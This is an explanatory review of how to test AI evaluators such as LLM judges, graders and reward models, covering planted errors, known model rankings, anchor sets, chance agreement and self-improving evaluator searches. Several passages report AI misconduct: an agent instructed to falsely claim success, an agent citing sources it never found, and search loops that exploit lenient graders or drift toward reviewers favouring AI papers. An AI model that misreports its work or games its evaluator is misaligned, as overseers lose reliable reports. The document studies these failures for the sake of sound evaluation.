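They started with questions and source passages, and had an LLM change one fact wherever it appeared in the passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. GPT, Grok and Gemini models then answered the questions using the altered passages, and more than half of the answers repeated the false fact. Because the models wrote the false facts into their answers, the errors fit in more naturally than if they had been edited in afterwards. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

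The study was mainly designed to test whether a model judges its own answers more leniently, which Zhang's experiment with code had left open. It found no sign of this for the planted errors. Judges caught the errors in their own model's answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges did on the same answers (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7).

Another LLM had labelled each answer by whether it repeated the planted claim. By those labels, the judges passed 17% of the answers that repeated the claim and flagged 19% of those that didn't. The 19% overstates how often the judges wrongly rejected an answer. A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. In one of the 22, the answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission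 but credited that agency with an accounting rule that the sources attribute to another body.

The judges had to find any error, but the labels recorded only one particular error. The method may have produced some of the unlabeled errors, because an answer that says its sources conflict can be right about the altered passages and wrong about the originals. Of the 209 apparent false alarms, 176 involved answers that either reported a conflict or declined to answer.

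So the 19% is a poor measure of how often these judges reject good answers. We can't get the true rate from the review either, because one person did it on a small sample targeted at particular kinds of case. The 17% is probably also too high, since only 6 of the 9 apparent misses in the review were genuine.

REFLECT largely avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same text, so any other errors appear in both. But a judge that reliably prefers the better version may still have the wrong standard for accepting either.

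### Several levels of damage

Researchers can test an evaluator that returns a score by giving it a series of increasingly damaged texts. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tests measures of factual accuracy this way, creating a fully ordered set of answers to each question. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) checks whether such a test gives the same results as human ratings.

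One study had LLMs rewrite reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, and scored the results with seven automatic text metrics in various settings. A metric does well if its scores fall as the damage increases. The study then ranked the metrics both by this test and by how well they matched human ratings of real outputs, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

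For questions in Czech, this correlation was between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the LLM and the prompt. For summaries it was 0.83 with one LLM and 0.04 with another, and for translation from English into Czech it never exceeded 0.5. For translation from Czech into Ukrainian it reached 0.95, partly because some versions of one metric, ROUGE, failed completely on Ukrainian. ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters by default. Both rankings put those versions near the bottom, which raised the correlation without showing that the test can tell which of the working metrics are better.

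The damage test must therefore be checked on each kind of work, and Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task may still need a small set of human ratings.

### How much planted errors resemble real ones

The result can depend on which model plants the errors. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) present a tool that makes some changes that should lower a judge's verdict and others that should not affect it. One of the judges they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was right about 98% of a set of answers to arithmetic word problems. When other models damaged answers that this judge had passed, it caught the damage 49% of the time for Qwen 3.8 Max and 68% for Kimi K3, although both used the same list of changes. Either the judge misses many broken solutions, or some of the changes left the solutions correct, as with equivalent mutants.

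Errors can look realistic without being representative of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of LLM-written faulty programs for student work, and rated the LLM's errors as more plausible than real students' errors. The LLM mostly produced textbook mistakes in conditions and boundaries, while the students' errors were messier, and 28% of them fitted none of the study's named categories.

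Real research failures can also be too large to plant with one edit. *Time to REFLECT* describes an agent that kept trying to open the same inaccessible paper and then cited "recent large-scale genomic experiments" that it had never found. Another agent's report on Canada's weapons policy broke down into strings of repeated words.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because the edited text can read unnaturally. Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of their planted contradictions. The raters judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the sentences around them, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

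Planted errors can imitate real ones more closely where there is a record of past errors. The method in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* uses 130,000 real bug fixes to create similar bugs, called mutants, in new code. For 93% of 1,991 real Java bugs, the tests that expose the bug also detected this method's mutants, compared with 58% and 32% for two earlier LLM methods. Nobody has a comparable record of why research ideas turned out to be poor.

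Even when planted errors are realistic, the measured f depends on their mix. An evaluator's f is the average of its rates of missing each type of error, weighted by how common that type is among the bad candidates. GPT-5.4 detected 91% of the REFLECT errors in which an agent chose the wrong tool, but only 37% of those involving wrong sources or unsupported claims. Its overall figure of 51% for tool use reflects the makeup of the test, where just 11 of 132 pairs involved the wrong tool. Turning such results into a value of f for a search requires knowing how often the search makes each type of error. Some bad candidates also contain no errors, such as a correct paper that contributes nothing new, and planting errors in a good paper won't produce them.

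### Ranking models whose order people already know

The second method uses models whose ranking on a task is already known, so nobody has to plant errors. A sound evaluator should give the better model's work higher scores on average. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used this method to build coding benchmarks from its own software.

An LLM agent collects past code changes and turns them into tasks. Other models attempt the tasks, and an LLM grader, GPT-5.5, compares each patch with the one that Meta's developers actually used and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A patch passes if its score reaches a threshold. The benchmark then has to satisfy checks that require no labels for individual tasks:

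- **Ordering:** each model must pass at least 5 percentage points more tasks than any model in a lower tier.
- **Difficulty band:** every model's pass rate must be between 10% and 85%, since a benchmark that is too easy or too hard can't separate the models.
- **Variance:** results must be stable when the runs are repeated. The five benchmarks in the study skipped this check because the agent did not repeat runs.

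If a benchmark fails, the agent repairs it, usually by choosing different tasks, and tries again. It may change the pass threshold only as a last resort, and it can't change the grader or the expected order without outside evidence. A person reviews every acceptance.

Shahidi and colleagues tested whether the checks catch bad graders by running four Claude models on 52 tasks and scoring the same patches with the real grader and several broken ones. The models were in three tiers, so five pairs of models had an expected order.

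| Grader | Pass rates: top tier / middle tier (two models) / bottom tier | Pairs in expected order by average score | Checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 73% / 65%, 71% / 64% | 5 of 5 | None under a relaxed rule |
| Reads only the agent's account of its work | 96% / 94%, 96% / 90% | 5 of 5 | Band |
| Sees the patch but no reference patch | 100% / 98%, 100% / 90% | 5 of 5 | Band |
| Compares with reference patches from other tasks | 0% for all | 0 of 5 | Band, ordering |
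| Scores length alone | 65% / 54%, 58% / 54% | 3 of 5 | Ordering |
| Real grader with a threshold of 10 out of 100 | 100% / 98%, 98% / 98% | 5 of 5 | Band |

The "relaxed rule" exists because the original checks would have rejected the real grader too. The grader put all five pairs in the expected order, but two of the gaps were only 1.9 percentage points (one task out of 52), short of the 5-point margin. Shahidi and colleagues had decided before rescoring that a grader would fail on ordering only if it missed that margin and also ordered at most three of the five pairs correctly by average score. In normal use, a person would review a case like this. Still, on a sample this small, failing the original check was weak evidence against a grader.

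The grader that read only the agent's account, and saw no code, is more worrying. It ranked every pair correctly, perhaps because better models also write more convincing accounts. Only the difficulty band ruled it out, and it would have passed with the threshold at exactly 94, though the accepted benchmarks used thresholds from 60 to 80. Like Canedo's test, this grader took its evidence from the thing it was judging. In a separate demonstration, the researchers told an agent to make no edits and then claim success. The agent's pass rate fell from 76% to 0% because that grader could compare the claim with what the agent had done.

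A grader can also get the right order by luck. Suppose it responds to a difference between the models that is unrelated to quality, so that any order of the four is equally likely. It will get all five pairs right one time in twelve, and at least four of them one time in four. The 5-point margin protects much better against pure noise. When Shahidi and colleagues shuffled results between models so that no true order existed, a random set of 96 tasks passed the checks at most 0.22% of the time.

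### What a passing grader can still get wrong

A grader that has the same error rates for every model can rank the models correctly despite making many mistakes. Suppose two models really solve 70% and 50% of the tasks. A grader that never passes a bad patch but rejects half of the good ones scores them at 35% and 25%. Another that passes 80% of good patches and 30% of bad ones scores them at 65% and 55%. Both graders pass the ordering and band checks.

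An evaluator that fails such a test is bad, provided the expected answers are right and the sample is large enough. Passing rules out some faults, but the evaluator may have others that the test doesn't detect. Shahidi and colleagues call their checks necessary but not sufficient, and also had engineers review a sample of the accepted benchmarks.

Three experts examined 30 tasks and 58 of the grader's verdicts on them. They rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had wrongly rejected a patch for lacking details that were in the developers' version but not in the task description. Most of the arguable verdicts followed the same pattern. If this problem lowers every model's pass rate alike, the ordering check can't detect it.

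A planted-error test of the same grader had also missed this problem. On 142 tasks, the grader rejected every patch that did nothing or belonged to another task, and passed all of the developers' own patches. But the developers' patches were also the reference patches, so the test could not show how the grader treats a correct patch that differs from the reference.

The review also has weaknesses. Only one expert rated each task, and the experts could see the models' names and the grader's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with the grader.

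### Where the known ranking came from

Shahidi and colleagues based the tiers on release order and public results. Public results come from other benchmarks, whose evaluators have their own errors. Those benchmarks also test models on other code, while a team builds its own benchmark to find out which models do best on the team's code. If a usually stronger model really is worse on that code, the ordering check will reject a benchmark that correctly ranks it lower.

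For one group of Meta's developers, two models from different tiers passed 70% and 68% of the first set of tasks. In response, the agent looked for larger code changes and used them to replace 81 of the 96 tasks, after which the pass rates were 67% and 59%. The first tasks may have been too easy to separate the models, or the models may have been about equally good at that group's ordinary work. For another group, a supposedly weaker model kept beating a stronger one, and the researchers rejected that set of tasks. The replacement benchmark used different models, so they never retested that pair. In a third case, they changed the ranking instead, putting two models in the same tier after several graders and a check that ran the code all suggested that the "weaker" one was at least as good.

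The strongest support for the accepted benchmarks comes from comparisons that were not used to build them. Across all five benchmarks, GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. Shahidi and colleagues predicted the direction of both differences in advance, and neither is likely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, which might partly explain the first difference but can't explain the second, because both sides used the same Claude model.

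Each of these comparisons took about 550 tasks to establish a difference of five or six points. In a search, the evaluator often has to choose between a candidate and a slightly edited copy of it, and nobody knows beforehand which is better.

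## Why a good score on labelled examples may not hold during a search

In most meta-evaluations, people label a sample of work and report how often the evaluator agrees with them. If the sample is fixed and kept apart from the search, it is called an *anchor set*. Unlike a planted-error test, an anchor set can contain real work with its natural mix of faults.

Some of the labels may come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges of code quality on 54 directories of code, but people scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is between one model and another, which the paper calls "a real weakness".

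Even if every label is correct, a high score can be largely due to chance or a small sample. The search may also produce candidates unlike the labelled ones.

### How much of the agreement is chance

Suppose again that an evaluator passes 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, and that one candidate in twenty is good. It is right 94.25% of the time, which is slightly less often than an evaluator that rejects everything, which is right 95% of the time.

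Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, po, with the agreement pe that would arise if verdicts and labels had the same totals but were unrelated:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe).

The first evaluator accepts 8.75% of candidates, so pe = 0.05 × 0.0875 + 0.95 × 0.9125 = 0.871, and κ is 0.55. For the evaluator that rejects everything, po and pe are both 0.95, and κ is 0.

Norman and colleagues calculated the raw match rate and kappa for their 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, labelled with experts' preferences. The judges matched the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw match rate.

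Chance agreement explains only part of that gap. A judge that matches 85% of evenly split two-way labels should have a kappa of 0.70, but the best judge had 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from ties, because the raw match rate excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

The judges' ranking also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, 15 places lower (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges differ by less than one point of kappa on average, so anyone choosing a judge by its rank there would be relying heavily on noise.

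Kappa also varies with the base rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for using the average of t and 1 − f instead, which gives 0.875 for the first evaluator above and 0.5 for the one that rejects everything. But when good candidates are rare, anyone running a search needs to know f itself.

A judge that usually agrees with the labels can also have a large bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that is right about 90% of a system's outputs can overstate or understate the system's success rate by 10 points. Without further assumptions, such a judge is guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if their true success rates differ by more than 20 points. Conversely, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that a judge can rank search engines much as people do while disagreeing with people about individual documents, and recommends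 checking agreement label by label.

### No false accepts in 111 attempts

When two programmers change the same lines of code, someone has to resolve the conflict before merging their work. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge proposed resolutions by comparing them with what the developers had done. Shen first tested this judge on 292 human-labelled resolutions from older merge tools.

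| | People call it acceptable | People call it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 117 | 0 |
| Judge rejects | 64 | 111 |

The judge is strict, with t = 117/181, or 65%. It made no false accepts, so Shen concludes that its acceptances can be trusted and that any success rate measured with it is a lower bound.

An evaluator that accepts none of 111 bad resolutions may still have a false accept rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false accepts among n independent bad candidates is (1 − f)^n. This drops to 5% when nf is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on f after no false accepts is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 111 bad resolutions, the limit is about 3/111, or 2.7%.

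In Shen's sample, 62% of the resolutions were acceptable, so a false positive rate f of 2.7% would have little effect on precision. But in a search where only 1% of candidates are good, precision would be 0.0065 / (0.0065 + 0.0267), so only about a fifth of the accepted candidates would be good. The test is equally consistent with an f of zero, in which case all the accepted candidates would be good.

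To show that f is at most 1%, someone has to label about 300 bad candidates and find that the evaluator rejected every one. One false accept raises the number needed to about 470, and two raise it to about 630. To be likely to pass, the evaluator also needs an f well below 1%, because an evaluator with a true f of 0.5% rejects all 300 bad candidates only 22% of the time.

Even an f of 1% may be too high, because with Shen's t and a base rate of 1% it gives a precision of 40%. Showing that precision is at least 90% would require testing the evaluator on about 4,100 bad candidates and finding no false accepts.

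These figures assume that the examples are independent. Shen's 292 resolutions come from at most 180 merges, each attempted by up to five tools, so some are different answers to the same conflict. The real limit on f is therefore probably somewhat above 2.7%.

Some tests use far fewer examples. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and other physical equipment, describes an agent that had to build its own success detector. The agent calibrated the detector on 16 attempts at placing an object. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. It also decided when each attempt ended and what went into the agent's memory. The run scored 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same setup. Sixteen examples could not have ruled this out. Even if all 16 had been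 failures and the detector had identified every one correctly, f could still have been as high as 17%.

### Can cheap verdicts replace expensive labels?

A judge can grade thousands of outputs for the price of a few human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat those grades as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining several prompts. A better approach is to measure the judge's bias on a small labelled sample and subtract it. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 outputs that people have also labelled, the judge passes 72% and the people pass 65%. The judge's pass rate on that sample is 7 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 outputs is 63%.

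Dorner and colleagues calculated how many labels this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then even with unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method can get more from n labels than n / (1 − ρ²) labels would give without the judge. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it is judging. In that case, as Kohli notes, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

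Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge's verdicts on those answers are also 90% accurate. At best, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones. All the errors are then among 20 flagged answers, but half the flags are false alarms, and finding that proportion requires labels. The squared correlation between verdicts and labels, ρ², is 0.44 in this case, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as useful as 180 labels alone. If the judge instead passes all 100 answers, it is still 90% accurate, but its verdicts add nothing.

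Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, they exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the system, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of ten. The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests, choosing what to label more carefully rarely saved more than a factor of two either.

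As stated, the theorem covers systems that are right at least half the time, but in many searches fewer than half the candidates are good. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout leaves a correlation unchanged, so the same limit holds when good candidates are rare and the evaluator is right no more often than one that rejects everything. The evaluator with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05 meets this condition at a base rate of 0.05. Combined with its verdicts, 100 labels estimate the base rate as precisely as 150 labels would alone. If f were 0.01, they would be worth about 270. Verdicts therefore save the most labelling when the evaluator is already good.

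### Late candidates are harder to tell apart

Test sets often compare systems of very different ability, while a developer mostly compares versions of a system that are nearly alike. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges on pairs of systems close in capability and found that every judge's correlation with human judgements was low. Judges that compared each system with a single reference model worked well only for systems within a certain range of ability, even when their overall correlation on the standard test was high.

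Under the formula that Xu, Tan and colleagues use for judges of paired answers, a judge with γ = 1 prefers the better of two candidates 88% of the time when they are two units of quality apart, but only 55% of the time when they are 0.2 units apart. An anchor set made up of pairs two units apart would make this judge look reliable. It would take roughly 800 labelled pairs that are 0.2 units apart to distinguish 55% from guessing.

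Vague standards are only part of the problem. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), LLM evaluation systems fell well short of perfect accuracy even when the right outcome was unambiguous. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of separating candidates of similar quality and predicts that a stronger model would do better.

An anchor set for a search should therefore include pairs of a parent and its edited child from both early and late rounds, although these pairs are also the hardest for people to label.

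### Selection changes what the evaluator sees

Even if the candidates don't get closer together, the search changes them by building on whatever the evaluator accepts. Suppose that 2% of bad candidates have a flaw the evaluator misses 80% of the time, and that it misses the flaws in the rest only 1% of the time. Then f is 2.6%, which Shen's test would not rule out, and a sample of 111 bad candidates would contain about two with this flaw. But 62% of the bad candidates that the evaluator accepts have it. If the bad candidates in the next round descend from the accepted ones and inherit their flaws, f rises to 50% even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

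Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* describes a slower version of this in research on search engines and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Researchers check an LLM judge against human assessors on existing systems and find that the two agree well. Developers then put similar judges inside their systems, for instance to reorder the documents found, and human assessors confirm that this improves results. But these systems now choose their output by the same signal that later scores it, so the earlier agreement with people is no longer good evidence of the judge's quality. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 from BM25, an old keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine.

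A search loop has this circularity from the first round, since the evaluator that scores the candidates also selected their parents. Dietz thinks common safeguards such as using several judges or varying the prompt offer little protection, because developers can build them into their systems too. That seems right for safeguards that stay the same throughout a search, though a judge that the search never uses would at least take longer to exploit.

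Dietz also proposes a hypothesis to test: judges will lose the ability to separate the best systems, because a judge can recognise only the improvements that its own knowledge covers. Dorner and colleagues prove an extreme case for yes-or-no questions where the judge uses its own answers as the answer key. Suppose several systems all correctly answer every question that the judge answers correctly. A better system's additional correct answers must then be on questions the judge got wrong. The judge marks each of those answers as a mistake, so it ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order.

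Shen's judge is a small example of an evaluator whose good record didn't carry over. In the test on older tools, it made no false accepts in 111 attempts. Shen then used it to grade resolutions written by LLMs. Five of these failed a mechanical check for problems such as code that doesn't parse, and the judge accepted four of the five. Its task was to compare each resolution with the developers' version, so the four may not all count as errors by that standard, but the code was unusable.

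Bad candidates can also become harder to detect when the search doesn't optimise the judge's score. Li and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned a simulated robot's controller to place objects in a tray, using successes verified by the simulator. The robot's success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Before the tuning, an image-based judge that played no part in it accepted 31.1% of the failures in which the object was left hovering. Afterwards, it accepted 50.0% of such failures, because a larger share of them left the object below the rim of the tray, where hovering was harder for the judge to detect.

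In that study, the judge's acceptances still became more trustworthy overall because hovering failures fell from about 16% of attempts to about 2%. False accepts of this kind therefore dropped from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. A search in which successful attempts became rarer over time would not have this offsetting effect.

Corrections for known biases can stop working for the same reason. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested a method that corrects a judge's preference for longer answers. On Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers in which better answers tend to be longer, the judge found 58% of the top two answers without the correction and 52% with it. The correction helped on another set, where length was unrelated to quality. A search could move from the first situation to the second if longer candidates are better at first and the search then learns to produce candidates that are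 longer but no better.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

A *reward model* is a judge whose scores are used to train another model. Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on labelled examples, so it matters whether that accuracy predicts how well the trained model performs. The direct evidence that Li and colleagues collected on this question is limited and comes from robotics.

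Some evidence suggests that a good score on labelled examples can carry over to training. RoboReward 8B, a reward model for robots, had the lowest error of the 22 models compared on a benchmark of 2,831 recorded attempts. When researchers used it to train a real robot arm, success at picking up and placing an object rose from 5% to 50%. The arm reached 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the reward model and 75% with human rewards. On opening a drawer, it reached 80% with RoboReward 8B, 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 90% with human rewards. But this compares only two reward models, and the pick-and-place rates come from 20 trials each.

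CriticHack shows that a good overall score can hide poor performance on one kind of failure. A reward model scored a random success above a random failure 81% of the time, but only 37% of the time when the failure consisted of handling the wrong object, which is worse than guessing. Training a robot against a learned reward model raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's success signal raised wrong-object failures by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

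Higher accuracy probably helps, but an average over all kinds of failure is a poor guide to how much damage the reward model's errors will do. Training tends to increase whichever failures the reward model scores highly, and these may be a small part of the labelled sample.

### When more than one label is reasonable

Careful people could defend either verdict on some work. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a test set requires a single verdict anyway. When both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable, people and LLM judges may have different habits in choosing between them.

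Suppose 60 of 100 items have a clear answer and 40 could go either way. Most people say "yes" to those 40 when they have to choose. Judge A gets 51 of the clear items right and says "yes" to all 40 unclear ones, while Judge B gets 57 of the clear items right and says "no" to all 40. Against the majority labels, A scores 91% and B scores 57%, although A made nine mistakes on the clear items and B made three.

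Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial LLMs as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge that scored best under standard validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected when they allowed for comments with more than one reasonable rating. They recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. This applies at least as much to a search for good research papers, since reasonable reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is good enough.

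### Grading errors that look like bad work

A low score can also mean that the evaluator failed to find a right answer. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, gave LAMBDA, a system of LLM agents for data analysis, 153 questions with a single number as the answer. A person read every transcript and found that 72 of the answers were right. Three automatic graders gave very different pictures of the same work:

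| Grader | Right answers credited (of 72) | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the last number in the output | 19 | 12% |
| Uses keywords to find the answer | 62 | 41% |
| LLM reads the whole output | 70 | 46% |

The true success rate was 47%. None of the graders accepted any of the 81 wrong answers, so by the rule of three their f could be as high as 3.7%. Zheng and Hsu report a precision of at least 96%, but almost half of the answers in their sample were right. If only one answer in a hundred were right, the LLM grader's precision could be as low as 21%.

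The grades also depended on how LAMBDA wrote its answers. LAMBDA tends to end with suggestions for next steps, which make the result hard to pick out from other numbers. When its output contained no clear answer, the researchers sent a follow-up asking for a single number. This raised the success rate measured with the LLM grader from 16% to 46%. They attribute most of the gain to clearer formatting and say the analysis changed only occasionally.

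A search over versions of LAMBDA would have recorded that follow-up as an enormous improvement. It is a useful change, but it says very little about whether the agents had become better at analysing data. The same grader can therefore have a high t for one version and a low t for the next. Measuring t on a fixed anchor set would miss this if all the examples came from a version that formats its answers well. (One person assigned all the labels in this study and could see the automatic grades at first, though checking a number against an answer key leaves little room for opinion.)

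### Checking what the loop has accepted

These problems suggest testing an evaluator on candidates from the search that uses it, and Li and colleagues advise developers to do this as well as testing it on a fixed set of examples. Their November 2026 survey found no study that measured how many of the changes accepted by a whole loop later fail an independent check. The survey covers programs for the physical world, so such a study may exist elsewhere. Of the 12 robot benchmarks and test protocols it compares in detail, only three report how often their judge is wrong.

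The report that comes closest to checking the whole loop follows one agent that spent 123 rounds trying to learn new robot skills. The agent made 847 proposals and accepted 57 changes, but it failed its target task in all 486 attempts. The report concludes that the number of accepted changes measures activity, and that progress must be measured separately.

Li and colleagues propose testing a random sample of accepted candidates with an independent check and reporting the share that fail, along with the sample size and margin of error. This share is one minus the evaluator's precision, so it already reflects the search's own base rate and mixture of flaws. But it leaves out false rejects and describes only the rounds sampled. Because the candidates keep changing, someone has to repeat the check as the search goes on.

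## Improving the evaluator within the search

An LLM judge is mostly a prompt and some code, so a model can edit it like any other program. While an evaluator guides a search over programs or papers, another search could try many versions of that evaluator and keep the best one. But choosing the best version requires a score for evaluators, and the regress argument applies to that score too.

*DecoEvo*, a method that improves an agent together with the rubric (the list of criteria) that grades it, does not score the rubric by how well the agent does under it. An edit can raise the agent's score just by making the rubric easier to satisfy, so an evaluator that accepts everything would rank best. But if the rubric stays fixed, once the agent meets the listed criteria, the search gets no information about qualities the rubric omits.

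Comparing evaluators with reference labels is safer, but the comparison can still go wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a search over prompts for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 each time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search promoted the placeholder prompt.

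The labels for such a comparison usually come from an anchor set, a fixed collection of labelled items kept apart from the search. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses one to monitor a judge that may change without notice, for instance when a provider updates the model. If the scores of new work fall, either the work or the judge may have changed. The anchor items and their labels stay the same, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. An anchor set can also be used to compare the old and new evaluators when a search changes its evaluator on purpose.

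### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The system that Iacob and colleagues built takes half its name from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. The other half comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Each candidate in the search is a workspace containing agents that do the task, an evaluator, and a "meta-agent" that edits all of them. The search proceeds as follows:

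1. It freezes one evaluator for a period called an *epoch*. Every paper or proof in that epoch gets its score from this evaluator.
2. Meanwhile, it produces edited evaluators and tests these challengers on an anchor set.
3. At the end of the epoch, it compares the challengers with the current evaluator, using a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy. The highest estimate wins, and the current evaluator stays if there is a tie.
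4. If a challenger wins, the search erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.
5. It starts a new epoch, about as long as all the earlier ones together.

The anchor set for paper reviewers has 100 papers, half of which a conference had accepted. The anchor set for proof graders consists of Olympiad proofs with human grades.

The cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts on anchor items. After seeing these results, someone who initially considered every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely would be 95% sure that the true accuracy was above this value.

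Suppose the current evaluator has been right on 80 of 100 anchor items and a challenger on 9 of 10. The challenger has the higher success rate, but its 5th percentile is about 0.64, compared with roughly 0.73 for the current evaluator, so the search doesn't promote it. If the challenger's total reached 27 right out of 30, its 5th percentile would be 0.77 and the search would promote it.

This rule protects against short track records, but not against small differences. If both evaluators have judged all 100 items, one with 81 right replaces one with 80 right, though chance could easily explain the difference. The search also tests many challengers and keeps the top scorer, so the winner has probably been lucky. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every challenger judges the whole anchor set, each replacement raises the score on that set, but the proof doesn't extend to the papers that the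 search will produce next.

Erasing the old scores matters because acceptance by a lenient reviewer is not equivalent to acceptance by a strict one. The search keeps the papers, so the new reviewer can re-score old work if the search returns to it. In a control run that kept the old scores, replacing the reviewer hardly changed the ranking of candidates (the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above), and the search eventually stopped replacing its reviewer.

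The growing epochs limit how much re-scoring this causes. Most of the main runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations. With checkpoints at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192, re-scoring everything at every checkpoint would take 16,383 evaluations. If the search could replace its evaluator after every evaluation, re-scoring could take about 75 million.

### What the search gained

Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 21.8% of the papers by an agent from a search with a fixed reviewer. They accepted 38.8% of the papers by an agent that the new search found using about the same number of tokens, and 40.5% of those by the best agent it found, which took about five times as many tokens. One of the four reviewers came from the new search, but acceptance still rises from 25.7% to 43.7% without that reviewer. The larger problem is that no human reviewed any of the papers. The search selected agents whose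 papers an AI reviewer rated highly, so approval by other AI reviewers is weak evidence that the papers are good.

There is better evidence that a fixed reviewer stops being useful. In an experiment with a weaker model, Iacob and colleagues never replaced the reviewer. The search ended with a writer whose 75 validation papers all passed, so that reviewer could no longer have told this writer from a better one.

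Results on proofs were weaker. The new search used 37.9 million tokens to produce a prover that averaged 3.73 points out of 7, while the fixed-grader search had reached the same average with 21.5 million. After 88 million tokens, the new search's prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. But one of the three graders came from the new search, and without that grader the prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08. With standard errors of about 0.4, none of these differences is reliable.

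On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the search used an evolving code reviewer as well as tests. Its best coding agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), only two more than the best agent from the search without the reviewer (75.0%).

The reviewer's verdicts are also unlikely to have been responsible. The search found the winning agent after replacing the reviewer three times, and every reviewer in the run except the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches it judged. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that those reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Another possible explanation is that edits meant to improve the reviewer improved the coder directly, because the two share much of their code. In this run, 83% of the accepted code edits changed shared code or both roles.

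### A reviewer that favoured AI-written papers

The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of the human-written papers in a held-out test, but between 64% and 86% of the papers from the three AI writers, or 1.42 to 1.91 times as many. Iacob and colleagues corrected this kind of leniency in their own search by collecting AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted. They then scored new reviewers partly on how many of these papers they rejected:

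score = ½ × (share of good anchor papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of bad anchor papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of collected papers rejected).

On 100 held-out human papers, the outgoing reviewer accepted 38 of the 50 good ones and 4 of the 50 bad ones. The reviewer that the search chose under the new score accepted 31 of the good ones and 1 of the bad ones. It accepted 32% of these human papers overall and 29% to 31% of the papers by the search's two writers.

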